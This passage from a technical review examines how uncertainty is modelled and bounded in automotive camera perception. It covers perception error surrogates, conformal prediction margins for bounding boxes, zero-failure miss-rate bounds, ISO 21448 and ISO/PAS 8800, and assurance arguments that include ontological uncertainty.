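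The system coped with brief missed detections, probably because it smooths its input over time, but a geometric error in clear conditions made it brake unnecessarily. Testers who concentrated on bad weather would not have found this problem.

Fei and colleagues present a proof of concept. Their network is based on physical relations and engineering assumptions, and they have not yet calibrated it with a dataset. They report example runs, not failure rates. They conclude that modelled camera errors bring simulations closer to physical behaviour, but their experiments compare the model only with perfect sensing, not with a real car.

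Two of the assumptions may also have affected the outcomes. Ordinary non-maximum suppression deletes a box without widening the one it keeps, so the sudden braking may depend on how a particular system merges objects. Because the software samples failures at every time step, it tends to produce short gaps that the driver-assistance system can smooth over.

### What each model treats as random

Fei and colleagues call the fitted model of Piazzoni and colleagues a "black box" and contrast it with their own approach. The two approaches treat different things as random.

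| | Errors fitted to recordings | Errors derived from causes |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as random | Everything that varies within a cell, including unrecorded fog, light and dirt on the lens | Noise around each physical relation, and the final draw of a failure |
| Left unknown | Errors in conditions that the recordings lack | Whether the relations and thresholds fit this camera and detector, and any cause left out, such as glare |

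Evidence from real perception software supports the fitted model, but it averages over the weather in its recordings, so an engineer can't use it to predict what happens when fog thickens. The causal model can be used for this, though nobody yet knows how accurate its predictions are. Developers could address these limitations by adding weather to a fitted model, as Piazzoni and colleagues suggest, or by calibrating a causal one.

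Innes and Ramamoorthy distinguish between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in the surrogate itself. They expect epistemic uncertainty when simulated scenes are far from its training data, and aleatoric uncertainty when its inputs leave out something relevant. As with the missing fog column, uncertainty from an omitted input is aleatoric only for someone who can't add that input.

The causal model can also mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in a less obvious way. Suppose the contrast-to-noise ratio in a dark street is 4.5, midway between the thresholds. If that means an independent 50% chance of detection in each frame, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.1%. But the real detector may have a fairly sharp threshold that the engineers haven't measured. If that threshold is equally likely to lie above or below 4.5, there is a 50% chance that the detector will miss the car in nearly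 every frame. Nested sampling would draw the threshold in the outer loop.

### Checking the surrogate

Piazzoni and colleagues require that a car using a perception error model behave as it would with the real perception system. Checking this properly for a model fitted to real recordings would need physical tests. They consider it easier but less effective to check that the errors have the right size and distribution.

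Sadeghi and colleagues show that the easier check, comparing errors on test data, can mislead. Their noise-only substitute had a mean squared position error of 0.295, close to the detector's 0.273, yet with the substitute the car drove almost as if it had perfect perception. The substitute's position errors were about as large as the detector's, but it lacked the kind of error that affected driving. They could see this because their sensor was simulated, so their results show that the surrogate imitates a detector in CARLA but don't establish that it would do so on a real road.

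Engineers can test some parts against reality separately. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), on artificial rain for perception tests, requires realistic droplets and also compares the perception system's response in artificial rain with its response in real rain. If the two responses differ, it corrects the uncertainty range.

*Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (Reeb, Patel and colleagues, 2022) addresses the case in which engineers have tested each component but never the whole system. The method carries a limit on the simulation's inaccuracy from one component to the next.

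1. Measure how far the simulated inputs differ from real ones, using a distance between two sets of samples.
2. Take the test results for the first real component, and give each result a weight. Search for the weights that make the outputs differ most from the simulated outputs, while the inputs stay within the distance from step 1.
3. Use this largest difference as the limit for the next component, and repeat.
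4. At the end, find the highest failure probability that the final limit allows.

Suppose 10% of the simulated scenes have fog, but the first limit allows up to 30% on real roads. With the miss rates from the earlier fog example, 50% in fog and 10% in clear air, the overall miss rate is 14% in the simulation and 22% in the worst case. The next component then has to handle a miss rate of 22%.

Reeb and colleagues tested the method on eight mathematical problems, each with a true failure probability of 1%. With inaccurate component models and unrepresentative inputs, their upper limit on the failure probability was never below the true value in 40 runs. A standard statistical limit based on the simulation alone was too low in 67.5% of runs. A third method trains a second surrogate and uses its disagreement with the first as a safety margin. Its limit was too low in 75% of runs, so agreement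 between two surrogates is weak evidence that either is right.

Getting this reliability means accepting a very loose limit. In the same runs, the average limits for the eight problems ranged from 13.5% to 93%, although the true value was 1%. Engineers could use a limit of 13.5% to reject a bad design before expensive road tests, but not to show that a braking system is safe enough to sell.

The method also doesn't yet apply to closed-loop driving tests. It handles single, static signals, so it can't account for a missed detection that persists from frame to frame. Reeb and colleagues leave feedback loops and signals that change over time to future work. The method's mathematical guarantee requires component tests that cover every input the component will receive, which is impossible in an open context.

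## What can be guaranteed about a detector in an open context?

Developers can guarantee how often the edges of a detector's boxes will lie within a calculated margin of the object's true edges, and they can put an upper limit on the detector's miss rate. Both guarantees assume that the detector meets the same mix of conditions on the road as in the tests. In an open context, nobody can establish that from the test results alone. Safety standards therefore call for a wider argument, which includes reasons to think the tests were relevant and a plan to monitor the detector after release.

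### What a score of 0.8 should mean

If a calibrated detector gives 1,000 detections a score near 0.8, about 800 of them are right. Neural networks tend to give higher scores than their accuracy justifies. Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, trace this to the training labels, which give the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. The network lowers its loss by pushing its scores towards those extremes.

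A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number *T* before the softmax. Developers choose *T* using labelled images kept out of training. With *T* = 2, the motorised tricycle's logits of 4, 1 and 1 give "car" a score of 0.69 instead of 0.91.

The corrected scores are accurate only on average, and only for the mix of conditions in those held-out images. Suppose 90% of the detections scored 0.8 come from clear days, when 84% of them are right, and 10% come from fog, when 44% are right. Overall, 80% are right, so the detector is calibrated at this score, even though 0.8 is too low for clear days and too high for fog. In a week when half of these detections come from fog, only 64% will be right.

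### Conformal prediction for boxes

Conformal prediction gives each edge of a predicted box a range with a stated coverage rate, which is the share of true edges that fall inside their ranges. It works with any trained detector.

1. Run the detector on labelled images that played no part in training, and match its boxes to the hand-drawn ones.
2. Record the distance between the predicted and true left edges for each of the *n* matched boxes.
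3. Choose an acceptable failure rate α. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call this error *q*.
4. For a new box, report a range from *q* pixels left of the predicted edge to *q* pixels right of it.

With 99 errors and α = 0.1, the position is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 12 pixels, a new edge predicted at pixel 200 gets a range of 188 to 212.

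If the new box comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank when all 100 errors are sorted by size, so the chance that it is among the smallest 90 is 90%. A poor detector gets the same coverage as a good one, but with wider ranges.

A box has four edges, and if each falls outside its range 10% of the time, as few as 60% of boxes may have all four edges in range. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by four. In the example, *q* would then be the 98th smallest error instead of the 90th.

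*Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle et al., 2024) calculates a separate margin for each class. Since the detector may have the class wrong, the method builds a set of classes that contains the true one 99% of the time, then uses the widest margin in that set. If the set is "car" and "truck", with margins of 20 and 35 pixels, the box gets a margin of 35 pixels.

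They also compared the simplest version of their box step with an ensemble and with Gaussian YOLOv3, which computes its ranges from a predicted variance. The target on COCO was 90% coverage of whole boxes.

| Method | Boxes with all four edges in range | Average width of each range |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian YOLOv3 | 8% | 7 pixels |
| Ensemble of five Faster R-CNNs | 21% | 12 pixels |
| Conformal, YOLOv3 | 88% | 62 pixels |
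| Conformal, Faster R-CNN | 88% | 55 pixels |
| Conformal, Sparse R-CNN | 89% | 42 pixels |

The ensemble and the predicted variance may still rank boxes well, but their ranges were far too narrow to use as safety margins. The conformal ranges came close to the target, but only by being very wide. A range of 55 pixels allows an error of about 28 pixels either way, so the ranges for the left and right edges of a pedestrian 40 pixels wide would overlap.

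A single fixed margin also gives uneven coverage across object sizes. On BDD100K, Timans and colleagues found that it easily covered small objects but too often failed to cover large ones. Scaling the margin by the disagreement within an ensemble made coverage more even.

### Scaling the margin by predicted variance

Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, get a similar effect without an ensemble. Their detector, EfficientDet-D0, predicts a standard deviation σ for each coordinate in the same pass as the box. They divide each held-out error by its σ, find *q* among these ratios, and report a margin of *q* × σ. If *q* is 1.5, an edge with σ = 2 pixels gets a margin of 3 pixels and one with σ = 8 gets 12.

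Tightness here is the IoU between the true box and the outer limit of the ranges, so a higher figure means less unnecessary widening.

| Test data | Coverage, fixed margin | Coverage, scaled margin | IoU, fixed margin | IoU, scaled margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% | 72% | 75.0% | 80.4% |
| BDD100K | 74% | 72% | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| CODA | 72% | 70% | 44.8% | 50.6% |

These tests allowed a 10% failure rate for each of a box's four edges, so they guaranteed coverage of only 60% of whole boxes. Every result exceeded that guarantee. A stricter test on KITTI allowed 5% per edge and used a class set, as in Timans's method. Both kinds of margin covered 88% of boxes in that test, and scaling raised the IoU from 59% to 70%.

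The scaled margins are a clear improvement but still wide. At an IoU of 46%, the widened box has roughly twice the area of the true one.

Ries and colleagues call σ aleatoric and argue that it indicates the difficulty of a particular image better than epistemic uncertainty does. The coverage guarantee holds whether or not that label is right. The held-out errors include those caused by fog and by poor training, and *q* corrects for both. A conformal range therefore reflects total error, and a team can't tell from its width whether more training images would narrow it.

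### When the road differs from the held-out images

The proof requires the held-out and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the combined list is equally likely. This condition fails in an open context whenever something appears more often than it did in the held-out images, including anything that was absent from them.

Suppose edge errors on clear days follow a bell curve, and a margin of 12 pixels covers 90% of them. If fog doubles the typical error, the same margin covers only about 59%.

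Coverage can also differ between conditions even when the guarantee holds. If fog makes up 10% of both the held-out and the new cases, coverage of 95% in clear air and 45% in fog averages 90%. Timans and colleagues can guarantee coverage for each class separately, but they cite a proof that no method can guarantee it for each image without assumptions about the data.

In the CODA experiment, Ries and colleagues used a detector trained on BDD100K but took the held-out errors from CODA, in random splits of 80% for calculating the margin and 20% for evaluation. The result shows that developers can restore coverage in a new setting once they have labelled images from it. The experiment didn't test what happens when conditions change after the margins are calculated, such as when a car enters fog with margins calculated on clear days. Ries and colleagues list changes in weather, lighting and sensors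 among the conditions that could invalidate the guarantee.

Developers can correct for some known shifts by reweighting held-out errors. For example, if fog accounts for 10% of the held-out boxes but 30% of those on the road, they can give errors in fog more weight. This does not help with a condition that has no held-out examples.

### Guarantees and missed objects

Timans and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only objects the detector finds. If a detector finds 700 of 1,000 pedestrians and its ranges are correct for 90% of those, only 630 of the 1,000 pedestrians, or 63%, have a box with a correct range.

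The matching step also leaves out some large errors. Timans and colleagues matched a detection to a hand-drawn box only if their IoU was at least 0.5. In the earlier example of a pedestrian 40 pixels wide, a sideways shift of 30 pixels reduced the IoU to 0.14. Such a box would count as a miss and a false detection, so the software would choose *q* without including the 30-pixel error.

Developers could use held-out objects to choose a score threshold that keeps the miss rate below a stated limit. But lowering the threshold can't help detect a pedestrian if the detector produced no candidate box for them. The held-out miss rate also excludes motorised tricycles if the annotators had no class for them.

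### Zero misses in 3,000 tests

A finished detector normally returns the same boxes for the same image, so its misses aren't random like coin tosses. But Aravantinos and Schlicht compare them to random hardware failures, because a tiny shift in a pedestrian's position can change the result in ways engineers can't foresee. A miss rate describes this variation across encounters.

The engineers' uncertainty about the miss rate itself is epistemic, and Gansch and Adee note that it shrinks with more observations. A confidence bound shows how far the true rate could plausibly lie above the observed one.

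If a detector has a miss rate *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a miss is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

If a detector completes 3,000 tests without a miss, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 0.001. A detector with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing them all without a miss. One miss in the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to about 0.0016.

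The formula that Werling and colleagues use gives an average plausible miss rate of 1/3,002, or about 0.0003, after the same clean record. The bound is three times as high because it is a cautious limit rather than an average.

Both figures require independent tests. If the 3,000 images show 30 pedestrians in 100 video frames each, the developers may have little more than 30 independent tests, and the bound is then nearly 10%.

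The tests must also represent the conditions the detector will meet on the road. If a tenth of real encounters happen in fog but no tests were done in fog, the detector could miss every pedestrian in fog and still produce the same test results. Its overall miss rate could then be about 10%, a hundred times the calculated bound. If the tests included 300 encounters in fog and the detector missed none, the upper bound on its miss rate in fog would be about 1%.

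*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reports that a German research project considers a 1% failure rate suitable for detecting hazards on railway tracks. About 300 tests without a failure would support that figure. The paper also discusses dividing the operating environment into many narrowly defined parts and testing each one. With 500 parts, 300 tests of each would total 150,000, and any part missing from the list would remain untested.

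### What the safety standards ask for

ISO 26262, carmakers' established safety standard, deals with malfunctions such as a broken circuit or a software bug. A detector can miss a pedestrian in fog without any such fault. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers this kind of danger. Its aim is the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in a system's specification or limits to its performance.

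Burton's *Safety assurance under uncertainty* (2022) illustrates the idea with the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car failed to recognise a pedestrian correctly and killed her. Burton also lists failures by the safety driver, the company's management and the regulators, so a better detector would have addressed only part of the problem.

ISO divides the work into several stages:

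1. Specify the function and its design.
2. Identify the hazards, and set acceptance criteria for the risk that will remain.
3. Look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that could expose a weakness.
4. Change the system or restrict its use.
5. Test known scenarios, and evaluate the remaining risk from unknown ones.
6. Decide on release, then monitor the system in operation.

The newer ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI components. It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue convincingly that no unreasonable risk remains. It concentrates on machine learning in general, without detailing specific methods such as deep neural networks. ISO now lists both documents as due for revision.

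Developers still have to decide how much risk is acceptable and what evidence is enough. In 2025, Thomas and Conrad found no universally accepted rules for safety-critical machine learning in any industry.

### Uncertainty in an assurance argument

An assurance argument connects a safety claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) expresses the central claim as a probability. If the assumptions about the road hold, the probability that the detector meets its requirements must reach the acceptance criterion.

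A detector's miss rate on the road depends on how often each situation occurs there, whereas a simple test score counts every sample equally. If the test images contain too little fog, more tests with the same mix would only make the engineers more certain of the wrong miss rate. Burton and Herd use the term "assurance uncertainty" for doubt about the gap between the measured and true rates.

They adapt a scale by the economist Sheila Dow to sort the doubts in an argument. The table's examples apply it to a pedestrian detector.

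| Level | Source of doubt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Variation between cases | Whether the detector will find the next pedestrian |
| 2 | Limited confidence in a measured probability | Whether the miss rate is really below 0.001 |
| 3 | Incomplete or irrelevant evidence | Whether the tests included enough fog |
| 4 | Poor knowledge of how the problem is structured | Whether every list of road users omits the same one |

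Level 1 is aleatoric, and the other three are epistemic. Statistical methods work well at the first two levels. At level 4, Burton and Herd expect engineers to rely largely on judgement. They consider an argument strong only if the uncertainty is mild at all four levels, so a tight confidence bound can't make up for an unrepresentative test.

Giving a whole cause or a whole component a single label can hide some of these levels. *Uncertainty Representation in a SOTIF-Related Use Case with Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Patel and Jung, 2025) classifies fog density as aleatoric in a laser-scanner example based on ISO 21448, although weather records could reduce the engineers' doubt about how often a road has fog.

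Burton and Herd apply their method to a neural network that recognises pedestrians. One weak point is that engineers cannot fully define what a pedestrian looks like. They suggest requiring the system to detect every obstacle, human or not, and placing tighter limits on where the car may drive. Both changes make the claim easier to support, even if the statistics do not improve.

A second weak point is the monitor that should flag unfamiliar inputs. Such inputs are rare and hard to define, so it is difficult to show that the monitor works. Burton and Herd suggest dedicated tests with synthetic images, although these can't include an object that nobody has thought of.

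Aravantinos and Schlicht similarly argue that developers who use an uncertainty estimate as a warning should first list the dangerous faults, such as a missed pedestrian or a car mistaken for a pedestrian, and then measure what share of each type the estimate detects.

Some researchers have tried to calculate a single confidence figure for a whole argument. Burton and Herd object that the inputs to such a calculation are subjective. Burton also holds that numbers alone cannot support the argument, because both the targets and the evidence that they have been met are uncertain. He recommends introducing automated driving in limited settings first and expanding it while monitoring the risk. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) likewise concludes that an open context requires diligent monitoring in the field.

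### Is ontological uncertainty a third kind?

Gansch and Adee distinguish a third kind of uncertainty besides aleatoric and epistemic, called ontological uncertainty, which concerns what a model leaves out. In their example of two planets, imprecise estimates of how the planets move cause epistemic uncertainty. A third planet that nobody has considered causes ontological uncertainty, because it makes the model wrong rather than just inaccurate. *Safe AI* (2022) applies the term to the gaps that an open context inevitably leaves in a system's specification.

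By most definitions, uncertainty about the third planet is still epistemic, since finding the planet would remove the uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's "model uncertainty" already covers the possibility that the type of model is wrong. Gansch and Adee acknowledge that the boundary is blurred and suggest judging by how surprising a new observation is.

Gansch and Adee treat ontological uncertainty as a separate category because it calls for different remedies. In their example of a camera and classifier, 10% of encounters are with unknown objects, and the system reports nothing in 70% of those. Unreported unknown objects therefore make up 7% of all encounters, compared with about 4% for missed cars and pedestrians. The figures are invented, but in a case like this, further tests with cars and pedestrians could leave the larger danger untouched. Gansch and Adee also doubt that measures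 inside the car, such as networks that estimate their own uncertainty, can do much about ontological uncertainty, and they favour observation in the field.

The category is best understood as part of epistemic uncertainty, close to the kind that Young says only a different source of data can reduce. It is useful in a safety argument because the bound of 0.001 from 3,000 failure-free tests does not cover it.

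Engineers who give unknown objects a probability of 10% have made those objects part of the model, and can try to check that number. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, uses the number of kinds of object that have appeared exactly once. If field monitoring records 100,000 road users, and 50 of them are the only example of their kind, the chance that the next one is of an unseen kind is about 50/100,000, or one in 2,000. The estimate assumes that the mix of traffic stays the same and that someone recognises each new kind. If the monitoring relies on a detector that labels every motorised tricycle "car" with a score of 0.93, the records will count the tricycles as cars, not as a new kind.
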